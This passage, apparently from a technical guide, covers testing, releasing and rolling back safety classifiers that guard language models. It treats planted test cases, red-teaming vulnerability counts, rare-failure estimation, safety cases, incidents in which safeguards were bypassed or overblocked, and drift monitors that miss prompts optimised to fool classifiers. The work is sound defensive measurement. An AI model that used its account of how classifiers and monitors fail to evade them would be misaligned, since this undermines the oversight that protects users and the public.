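
If real cases are too rare, the staff can create their own. An earlier section suggested planting known harmful conversations in the reviewers' queue to measure how many the reviewers miss. Planting them in live traffic measures what the classifiers miss:

1. Specialists write test requests covering the severe harms that the classifier should stop.
2. Test accounts send them through the same products and connections that ordinary users have.
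3. Both classifiers score each conversation without knowing that it is a test, and the service discards the model's reply.
4. The staff count the catches and remove the tests from all other statistics.

Suppose the staff plant 400 test cases. The old classifier catches 360 and the new one 380, with 30 caught only by the new classifier and 10 only by the old one. McNemar's test gives z = 20/√40 = 3.2, which is strong evidence that the new classifier is better on these cases. The old classifier missed 40 cases in this test. If real misses occurred once every ten days, 40 of them would take more than a year to accumulate, and the staff would have no reliable way to find them.

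The rule of three is much more useful for planted cases. If a classifier catches all of 300 planted cases, its miss rate on cases like those is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to catch all of 3,000.

Planted cases also test everything around the classifier, so they can reveal blocking bugs like the one in Anthropic's public contest. Cunningham and colleagues call for end-to-end testing for this reason. A few planted requests on Anthropic's human feedback platforms could have shown within a day that nothing was blocking them.

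#### The airport precedent

Airports have used this method for years. Screeners who inspect X-ray images of baggage almost never see a real bomb, so a system called threat image projection inserts images of weapons into images of real passengers' bags. The screener learns straight away whether they caught it. Many countries require the system. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before resuming work.

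Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined how closely the planted images resemble real threats. Screeners at the European airport they studied caught 88% of the planted images. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic because the weapon was oddly positioned or no terrorist would put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had placed the weapon inside a bag.

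Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate on planted images probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider it suitable for comparing screeners, because those with higher hit rates also do better on a separate certification test.

#### Planted cases resemble known attacks

The same reasoning suggests that planted cases should be better for comparing two classifiers than for measuring either one's recall. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of attacks that use known methods and 50% of attacks that use new ones. If 40% of real attackers use new methods, true recall is 77%, but recall measured on planted cases that use only known methods would be 95%.

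The comparison can also unfairly favor the new classifier, a problem that is less likely with screeners. A company usually trains its new classifier on attacks discovered since it built the old one, so planted cases taken from the same collection will already be in the new classifier's training data. The staff should therefore write some cases after training has finished, keep them from the people who build the classifiers, and replace them regularly, since developers will tend to fix whatever failures the test reveals.

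OpenAI tests its GPT-6 Astra model both by rerunning jailbreaks found in earlier testing, to make sure they no longer work, and by having automated attackers search for new ones.

### Counting successful attacks

Red-teaming, which means paying people to try to break a classifier, can reveal failures that no one thought to plant. Cunningham and colleagues give results for four generations of Anthropic's system, including the two described in the first section. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions about dangerous weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

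| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | One-sided p-value against the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The p-values come from the conditional binomial test, which is also used for misses in a canary. The first two systems had 15 vulnerabilities between them, and the exchange classifier received 226 of the 921 attempts (24.5%). If the two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would have 2 or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

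The production system's vulnerability rate is 3.7 times lower than the first system's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from more than 100 times lower to 1.8 times higher. This is decent evidence that the production system isn't much easier to break, but it doesn't establish that the system is harder to break. Pooling the three later systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts and a p-value of 0.045, which suggests some real improvement. But that grouping could have been chosen after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a comparison planned in advance. If the true rates were those in the table, reliably telling the first and last systems apart would take about 900,000 attempts against each.

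The paper emphasises that nobody found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions, whereas attackers found four against the first system. But they made more attempts on the first system, so even if the two were equally vulnerable, all four successes would be against the first system more than a third of the time.

These calculations treat attempts as independent, although one attacker may submit thousands of small variations on an idea. The conditions also changed between systems:

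- The systems guarded different language models.
- From the third system onwards, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with their marking schemes.
- The number of attempts includes only people who had more than 5% of their requests refused. A stricter classifier would bring more people above that cut-off, which would increase the number of attempts and make the vulnerability rate look lower.

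The sample questions and larger rewards probably made attackers more effective, so the later systems may be better than they look in the table. The third change could instead make them look better than they are.

The attackers' skill also matters. No one in the bounty programme found an attack that answered all eight questions on the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The time needed to develop an attack is another useful measure. The four attacks that answered every question on the first system took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the attackers' own estimates. The only one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The difference is promising, but the second figure comes from one attack.

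The staff could compare the two classifiers more fairly by having the same people attack both, in random order, with the same questions, rewards and time. They shouldn't just test the new classifier on attacks that beat the old one, because the old one failed against all of those, so the new one could only look better.

Automated attackers make it easier to test classifiers under equal conditions. By October 2026, Anthropic had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with human bug bounties, using the same eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks that work across many requests to its GPT-5.6 models, and planned to keep searching after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests OpenAI's biological safeguards continually, independently of any one launch.

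### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Several statistical methods estimate the probability of a failure that is too rare to observe directly. Most of the research concerns how often a language model gives harmful answers, but the staff could adapt the methods to a model with a classifier by counting a reply as a failure only if it is harmful and the classifier doesn't flag it.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimation methods on very small models, with events as rare as one in a billion. They could check the estimates because the models were small enough to run about 4 billion times. Their best methods searched for inputs that cause the event, but the estimate is zero if the search finds none.

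How bad a zero estimate is depends on the cost of being wrong. The scoring formula Wu and Hilton used, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate, is:

penalty = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Under an existing formula for scoring estimates of rare-event probabilities, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so the estimates were adjusted using known true probabilities, which no one would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a formula that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. That choice changed the ranking of methods. The paper's own method usually did best when the penalties were roughly equal, but an older method that tends to overestimate could beat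 it when underestimates were penalized much more. A safety team would usually prefer to err on the high side. The results come from very small models, with one to four layers.

#### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling draws replies from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then gives each reply a weight to correct for the change. It is the same idea as labelling suspicious conversations more often and counting each one less. With k replies, where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

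probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × (original model's probability of x / altered model's probability of x)

Suppose the original model answers a dangerous request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model does so half the time. A sample of 500 replies from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. A sample of 500 from the altered model would contain about 250, with an average weight of 1/5,000 each. Adding up those weights and dividing by 500 gives the original model's correct rate of one in 10,000.

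In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried this on five open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, using 313 harmful requests. They made each model less safe by shifting its internal activations, and used a search to set the strength of the shift. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

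The same experiments show why testing each request once isn't enough. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was tried once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was tried 10,000 times.

The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It also assumes that the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered model almost never produces one of the original's kinds of failure, the sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the problem in the data. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request but left out requests where those samples contained no harmful reply, so their check can't show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures.

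The wording of a request can matter far more than sampling error. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case rising from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from real users, who choose their own. The researchers accurately predicted the worst case among unseen requests, but those were drawn at random from the same collection of reworded requests, unlike a new kind of attack.

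#### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, instead measure a series of models between a safe one and an unsafe one. They mixed the outputs of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version altered to stop it refusing, and measured how often each mixture complied with a harmful request. On a logarithmic scale, the rates fell roughly on a straight line, which they extended to estimate the rate for the unaltered model.

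For example, suppose the mixtures with 60%, 70% and 80% of the original model comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. The rate falls tenfold at each step, so if the trend continues, the original model should comply once in 100,000 tries. If the rate instead fell threefold at each of the last two steps, the original model would comply once in 9,000 tries, and if it fell thirtyfold, once in 900,000.

The researchers acknowledge that the straight line is only an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere. Staff can't check the last stretch of the line without the extensive sampling the method is meant to avoid. The saving of up to 30 times applies to the fairly easy task of separating requests the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. A method can rank requests well and still get their probabilities wrong.

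#### Breaking a rare event into steps

Nested-event simulation divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If one case in ten passes the first step, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for five steps, the probability of passing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With 20,000 samples at each step, estimating that probability takes about 100,000 samples, instead of the 10 million needed for direct sampling.

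The hard part is measuring how close a case is to failing. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates this closeness from the internal activations of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and uses it to estimate how often an automated attacker would succeed against Llama 3.1 8B. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger than 2.6%.

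The error rose to about 42% on another style of attack. Recalibrating with labelled examples of that style brought it down to 2.9%, but such examples don't exist for attacks that haven't been invented yet.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, its estimate is no more than 20 times too high. A limit on how far the estimate can be too low would be more useful, but the method doesn't provide a similar one. The results also depend on an assumed share of users who are attackers. The automated attacker succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, and failures became rare only when Wang and colleagues multiplied that rate by the assumed share, for example one in 1,000. If the real share were ten times higher, the risk would be ten times higher too.

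### Safety cases

No single method here can show that a classifier stops severe harm, so some organisations combine several in a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British military standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. There are two kinds, based either on the model being incapable of causing the harm or on safeguards being strong enough to prevent it. A classifier's performance matters mainly for the second kind.

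Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, work through an example of the second kind for an imaginary company. Red-teamers measure how long it takes to get answers to a set of dangerous requests. A separate team estimates how much time account bans would add. The company then combines these times with experts' judgments about how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed.

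In a simplified version for the invented service, suppose 200 people a year would try to misuse it for a severe attack. Of these, 20 would persist for the 30 hours it takes to get past the old classifier, but only 8 for the 60 hours the new one takes. If each person who persists has a 1% chance of succeeding, the expected number of attacks falls from 0.2 to 0.08 a year. This translates the red-teaming results into harm, which a count of vulnerabilities doesn't. But only the hours come from an experiment. The other figures are expert judgments, and the benefit could be much smaller if the experts are wrong about how long attackers persist.

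The example rests on several stated assumptions, including that the test requests are representative, that red-teamers are more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for, and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use. The company also has to forecast the risk a month ahead, because it may need that long to fix a new weakness. Changing the classifier could invalidate several of these assumptions, so the staff would need to repeat at least part of the red-teaming.

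Companies have published arguments with some of the same parts. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic relied on large-scale red-teaming of earlier classifier versions and on tests of the versions it was about to release. It also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Its February 2026 risk report covers classifiers, later monitoring, access controls, bounties, threat intelligence and rapid response.

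As part of its case for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at each one. The strength of this argument depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If an attacker has an independent 20% chance of getting past each of five steps, the whole chain succeeds 0.03% of the time. If any jailbreak that gets past one step gets past them all, the chain succeeds 20% of the time. This is why red-teamers look especially for attacks that work on all the test questions.

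Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report, on AI systems automating research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence.

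## Deciding whether to release, hold or roll back

By now the staff have a fairly exact count of false positives, a rougher estimate of misses, and the canary's results on the other guardrails. On the invented service, the new classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds, so the staff should release it if it passes the other guardrails, regardless of how they weigh false positives against misses.

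### Expected loss

Suppose instead that the new classifier saved 30,000 false positives a day but missed 10 more harmful conversations. The staff can then compare the expected loss, or average cost, of releasing it and of keeping the old one. If a false positive costs 1 and a miss costs R, releasing the new classifier changes the daily loss by:

10 × R − 30,000

This is below zero only if R is less than 3,000. Release therefore pays only if a miss costs less than 3,000 false positives.

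Uncertainty about the misses doesn't change that calculation, which uses only the average, but it does affect whether to wait for more data. Suppose the number of extra misses is equally likely to be 4 or 16 a day:

| Cost of a miss (R) | Average daily gain from release | Gain if 4 extra misses | Gain if 16 extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 | −2,000 |
| 2,900 | 1,000 | 18,400 | −16,400 |

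Holding a release is worthwhile when the decision is close and the missing evidence will arrive soon. If R is 2,000, holding for a week gives up 70,000 on average. Learning the true number would prevent a loss of 2,000 a day half the time, or 1,000 a day on average, so it would take 70 days to make up for the delay. If R is 2,900, holding for a week gives up only 7,000, and learning the true number would prevent an average loss of 8,200 a day.

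### Who sets the cost of a miss

A false positive wastes some of a user's time or gives them a worse answer, while a miss may lead to the injury of someone who has never used the service. Neither the engineers who built the classifier nor the managers whose revenue depends on fewer blocks should choose R alone. Whoever is accountable for the harm should consult specialists in each kind of harm, then approve R before the results arrive.

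The staff should set R by comparing one miss with one false positive, because weights on error rates are easy to misread. Google DeepMind's weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks would make R 10,000 on the invented service, even though they seem to favour users over safety. One more miss raises the miss rate by 1/100, which adds 0.05 to the weighted total, while one more false positive raises the false-positive rate by only about 1/10,000,000, which adds 0.000005. With that R, the staff would reject the trade above. If harm became ten times rarer, the same weights would make R 100,000, although each miss would be no worse than before.

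False positives can also make a service less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company chose high recall over precision for its cyberattack monitor, and warns that false positives add to the review queue and can delay the detection of malicious users. On deliberately difficult examples, only 24.1% of the replies the monitor flagged were high-risk, so reviewers would see about three false flags for every correct one.

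Misses also differ in seriousness. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily people can find them. The staff could use similar criteria to give each kind of miss its own R.

#### Why an average fails for catastrophic harm

Suppose an attack would do as much harm as 100 billion false positives, and experts think the new classifier raises the chance of one this year by somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected harm is equivalent to between 100,000 and 100 million false positives. The new classifier avoids 30,000 false positives a day, or about 11 million a year, so release is clearly right at the low end of that range and clearly wrong at the high end. The experts' estimate is a guess that can't be checked with a canary.

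Even in a reliable average, many small annoyances can add up to as much as one disaster. The company can apologise for the annoyances and fix their cause, but it can't undo the disaster. For the most severe subjects, the staff should therefore set a separate condition, such as a minimum recall on planted cases and a red-teaming result at least as good as the old classifier's. They can then use expected loss to choose among the classifiers that meet this condition.

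### Combining earlier evidence with live counts

A canary's count of misses means little alone, but the staff can add it to what they already know. Let λ be the new classifier's misses per million conversations. A gamma distribution can describe the staff's belief about λ before the canary, known as the prior:

prior ∝ λᵃ⁻¹ × e^(−bλ)

Its average is a/b, and it carries about as much weight as having seen a misses in b million conversations. If the canary then has k misses in n million conversations, the probability of that result is proportional to λᵏ × e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n in place of b. The new estimate is:

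(a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose we estimate from the shadow run and user reports that the new classifier has 10 misses a day, give or take about 2. That is one per million conversations, and a prior with a = 20 and b = 20 roughly matches this average and spread. A 1% canary then covers 1.4 million conversations over two weeks with no misses. The estimate becomes 20/21.4 = 0.93 per million, or 9.3 a day, and the 95% range moves from 6.1–14.8 a day to 5.7–13.9.

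Two clean weeks barely change the estimate because a classifier with 10 misses a day on full traffic would have a clean canary of this size about a quarter of the time. If the staff would have found only 30% of the misses, the canary counts as 0.42 million conversations and the estimate falls only to 9.8.

The shadow run may deserve less weight than this, since attackers hadn't yet had a reason to adapt to the new classifier. The staff can allow for that by reducing a and b together, which keeps the average but widens the range:

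| Weight of the earlier evidence | Before the canary | After no misses | After 5 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 misses in 20 million | 10 a day | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| 5 misses in 5 million | 10 a day | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| 1 miss in 1 million | 10 a day | 4.2 | 25 |

The staff should choose the weight before the canary starts, because someone who chose it afterwards could make two clean weeks look like strong evidence of safety or five misses look unimportant.

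### Rollback rules

Rolling back should usually require less evidence than releasing. The old classifier's error rates are better known, and a needless rollback lasts only until staff have investigated, whereas a bad classifier keeps doing damage until someone removes it.

Suppose R is 3,000. The new classifier, if it works as expected, is better than the old one by about 60,000 a day (30,000 false positives and 10 misses). A two-day rollback for no good reason would therefore cost 120,000. Now suppose the classifier has a fault that makes it miss 30 more harmful conversations a day than the old one, while still saving 30,000 false positives. It is then worse by 60,000 a day, and waiting ten days for firm proof would cost 600,000. The staff should roll back if:

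P(fault) × 600,000 > (1 − P(fault)) × 120,000

This holds whenever the probability of a fault is above one in six. In the release test, by contrast, a classifier that misses too much has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

Written rules save time in an emergency:

- The person on duty can roll back without approval if flags stop, if they double in any large product, or if replies become slower than a fixed limit.
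- An alarm from the sequential test, or one confirmed severe miss, starts a rollback unless the old classifier is known to be worse against that attack.
- The old classifier keeps running in shadow, so it can take over within minutes, and the staff rehearse the switch.
- The new classifier returns only after the staff have found the cause and repeated the shadow run.

A rollback also has to undo what the faulty classifier did to accounts. If a service restored the old classifier but kept the strikes issued by the new one, wrongly flagged users would still face restrictions. OpenAI, for example, tracks risk by account and uses a system of strikes. It tells users that recent activity in Codex, its coding product, can lead to extra checks in ChatGPT. Reporting a mistake doesn't lift those checks immediately. On the API, suspicious activity can temporarily limit access to a model, according to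 OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

#### When rolling back is the riskier choice

Suppose attackers publish a way past the old classifier and use it in 1,000 conversations a day. The old classifier misses all of these, while the new one blocks 99%. The new one also flags 30,000 more harmless coding conversations a day, which angers users. Rolling back would spare those users but let through 990 more harmful conversations a day, so it would be justified only if a miss did less harm than about 30 false positives. It would be better to keep the new classifier and raise its threshold for coding alone, if it still blocks the published method in coding conversations. Another option would be to send flagged coding requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them.

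The old classifier may also no longer work with the current service. If it is a probe and the company has since updated the model whose internal activations it uses, the staff may have to roll back both the classifier and the model, or neither.

### Claude Fable 5's withdrawal and return

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing it. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards by prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit one.

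Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. It describes the exposed behaviour as routine defensive work, which the classifier blocks only because the company deliberately designed it to block a wide margin of probably harmless requests.

Going back to the launch classifier would have restored the reported weakness, so Anthropic trained a new classifier and made the model available again on July 1. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier produces more false positives on routine coding but doesn't say how many more. It also reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but doesn't say how many attempts that rate is based on.

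If the bypass exposed only low-risk work, blocking it prevented little direct harm, and expected loss alone might have favoured the launch classifier. But the alternative to blocking it was probably a longer suspension, during which nobody could use Fable 5. The government's order in effect gave this kind of miss very serious consequences.

Anthropic doesn't mention a staged release of the new classifier, which could have let it measure the rise in false positives before everyone was affected. While Fable 5 was suspended there was no live traffic, but the company could have run any coding sessions it had stored from the first three days through the new classifier. After July 1, it could have started by applying the new classifier to a small share of users, while the launch classifier scored the same conversations without acting on them.

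A change in the share of conversations flagged can be detected within an hour. Suppose a service has 2 million coding conversations a day, and the old classifier flags 0.5% of them while the new one flags 0.6%. In one hour of traffic, the old classifier would flag about 417 conversations and the new one about 500. Even if the two ran on separate groups of users, chance would typically move that difference of 83 by only about 30.

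Keeping a control group on the launch classifier would have been hard to defend, since that classifier's weakness had led to a government order. A staged rollout would also have revealed little about the 99% figure, because few ordinary users try the reported technique.

### Overflagging in OpenAI's Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. A fast classifier picks out content about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then judges how risky it is. OpenAI sends some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

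OpenAI released the system knowing that it made both kinds of error. On the difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of risky requests and 88.8% of risky replies. In 1,375 hours, red-teamers found six jailbreaks that worked on all six of their test prompts. A separate group found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks shouldn't delay the launch, partly because other safeguards, such as account restrictions, would remain in place.

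Users soon complained of the opposite error. In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber posted a log from February 12 showing that GPT-5.2 had answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, and reported that the switch happened again after they verified their identity. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes what appears to be a notice in which the company acknowledges that checks were rerouting users and promises to add notifications.

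These complaints show that some people were rerouted without being told, but not how often this happened or how many of the flags were wrong. The system card gives no false-positive rate for ordinary traffic. Silent rerouting also makes appeals and retries useless as guardrail metrics, because users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. The subscriber investigated only because the replies had become slower and felt different. A service that reroutes should count the conversations the substitute model answers and label a sample of them.

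The July rollback involved a different system, Codex's automatic reviewer Guardian, which follows a written prompt when it judges the coding agent's actions. The personal blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* reports that version 0.144.0 changed this prompt on July 9. According to OpenAI's July 13 release note, which the post quotes, version 0.144.2 "restored the previous Guardian auto-review policy" after "a prompting regression".

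The quoted note is evidence that the rollback happened, but not for the blog's account of its cause. The blog says the new prompt treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, but doesn't say how many users were affected. It also discusses the reviewer and the cyber classifier as if they were one system. Still, when a language model makes safety decisions, editing its prompt replaces the classifier, even if the model stays the same. Running the old and new prompts on the same actions before the release would have revealed a large rise in blocks.

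### Measurement after full release

The new classifier's error rates will change after release as attackers adapt and ordinary use shifts. A permanent random audit sample can reveal a large change that no classifier picks up, although, like the labels from the "neither" cell, it is too small to estimate ordinary misses. If staff label 1,000 conversations a day, drawn uniformly from all traffic, and a new jailbreak spreads to 10,000 conversations a day, the sample will contain about one of those conversations daily.

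The old classifier can keep scoring all traffic in shadow. It currently catches 5 harmful conversations a day that the new one misses. If that number rose to 15, attackers would probably have found a weakness in the new classifier that the old one doesn't share. Running the old classifier in shadow takes computing power and review time, but its errors don't affect anyone.

Keeping a small group of users on the old classifier can reveal slower effects, such as people gradually leaving because of blocks, but these users get worse treatment without having agreed to it. A 5% group on the invented service would have about 1,500 extra false positives a day, as well as the extra misses. Attackers could also look for the group, and opening 20 accounts would give them a 64% chance of getting at least one into it. If the staff keep this group, they should give it an end date and apply the new classifier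 to the most severe subjects in both groups.

#### Checks for drift

A drift monitor checks for changes in a classifier's scores without using labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set and raised an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeded a threshold. The 800 test runs covered four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts and real jailbreaks. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones.

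In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching unchanged stream. With the shorter window, detection took about 40 prompts on average. All the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream.

These results come from an abrupt switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is much easier to detect than a realistic rise in harm. In a simulation where changed prompts made up a constant share of traffic, the monitor detected them in at least 80% of runs only when that share was at least 20%. Two methods designed to detect small, lasting changes reached the same detection rate at 4%. On the invented service, 4% is 4,000 times the normal prevalence of harm, so a monitor like this could detect a change in ordinary use but would almost certainly miss an increase in attacks.

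Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong gave one classifier a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and code, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Staff should therefore set the threshold on their own recent traffic, and the random audit sample is a good source of it.

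A monitor that reads only a classifier's scores can miss prompts optimised to fool that classifier. Leong's monitor missed one set of them in 38 of 40 runs, because the classifier scored most of them like ordinary harmless text. Comparing two classifiers worked better. A second classifier gave a sharply different score to 37 of 49 prompts that the attacked classifier ended up passing. This supports keeping the old classifier running in shadow, although attackers who can study both may learn to get past both.

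Leong also tried to correct the classifiers automatically after an alarm. The method reports a set of possible labels for each prompt and aims to include the true one 90% of the time. To do this, it gives more weight to older labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the weights all fell to the same minimum value, so the correction did almost nothing and produced no error message. Simplifying the classifiers' internal data before calculating the weights raised one classifier's success rate from 55.5% to 88.5%, but Leong measured this on only one kind of change.

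After a drift alarm, the staff should label new conversations instead of relying on an automatic correction. They should also rerun the planted cases every month and whenever the guarded model changes, and check how many conversations have no valid score. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens per safety judgment, none of them gave a valid score in 100 attempts, and software that treats an empty reply as "safe" would have let everything through.
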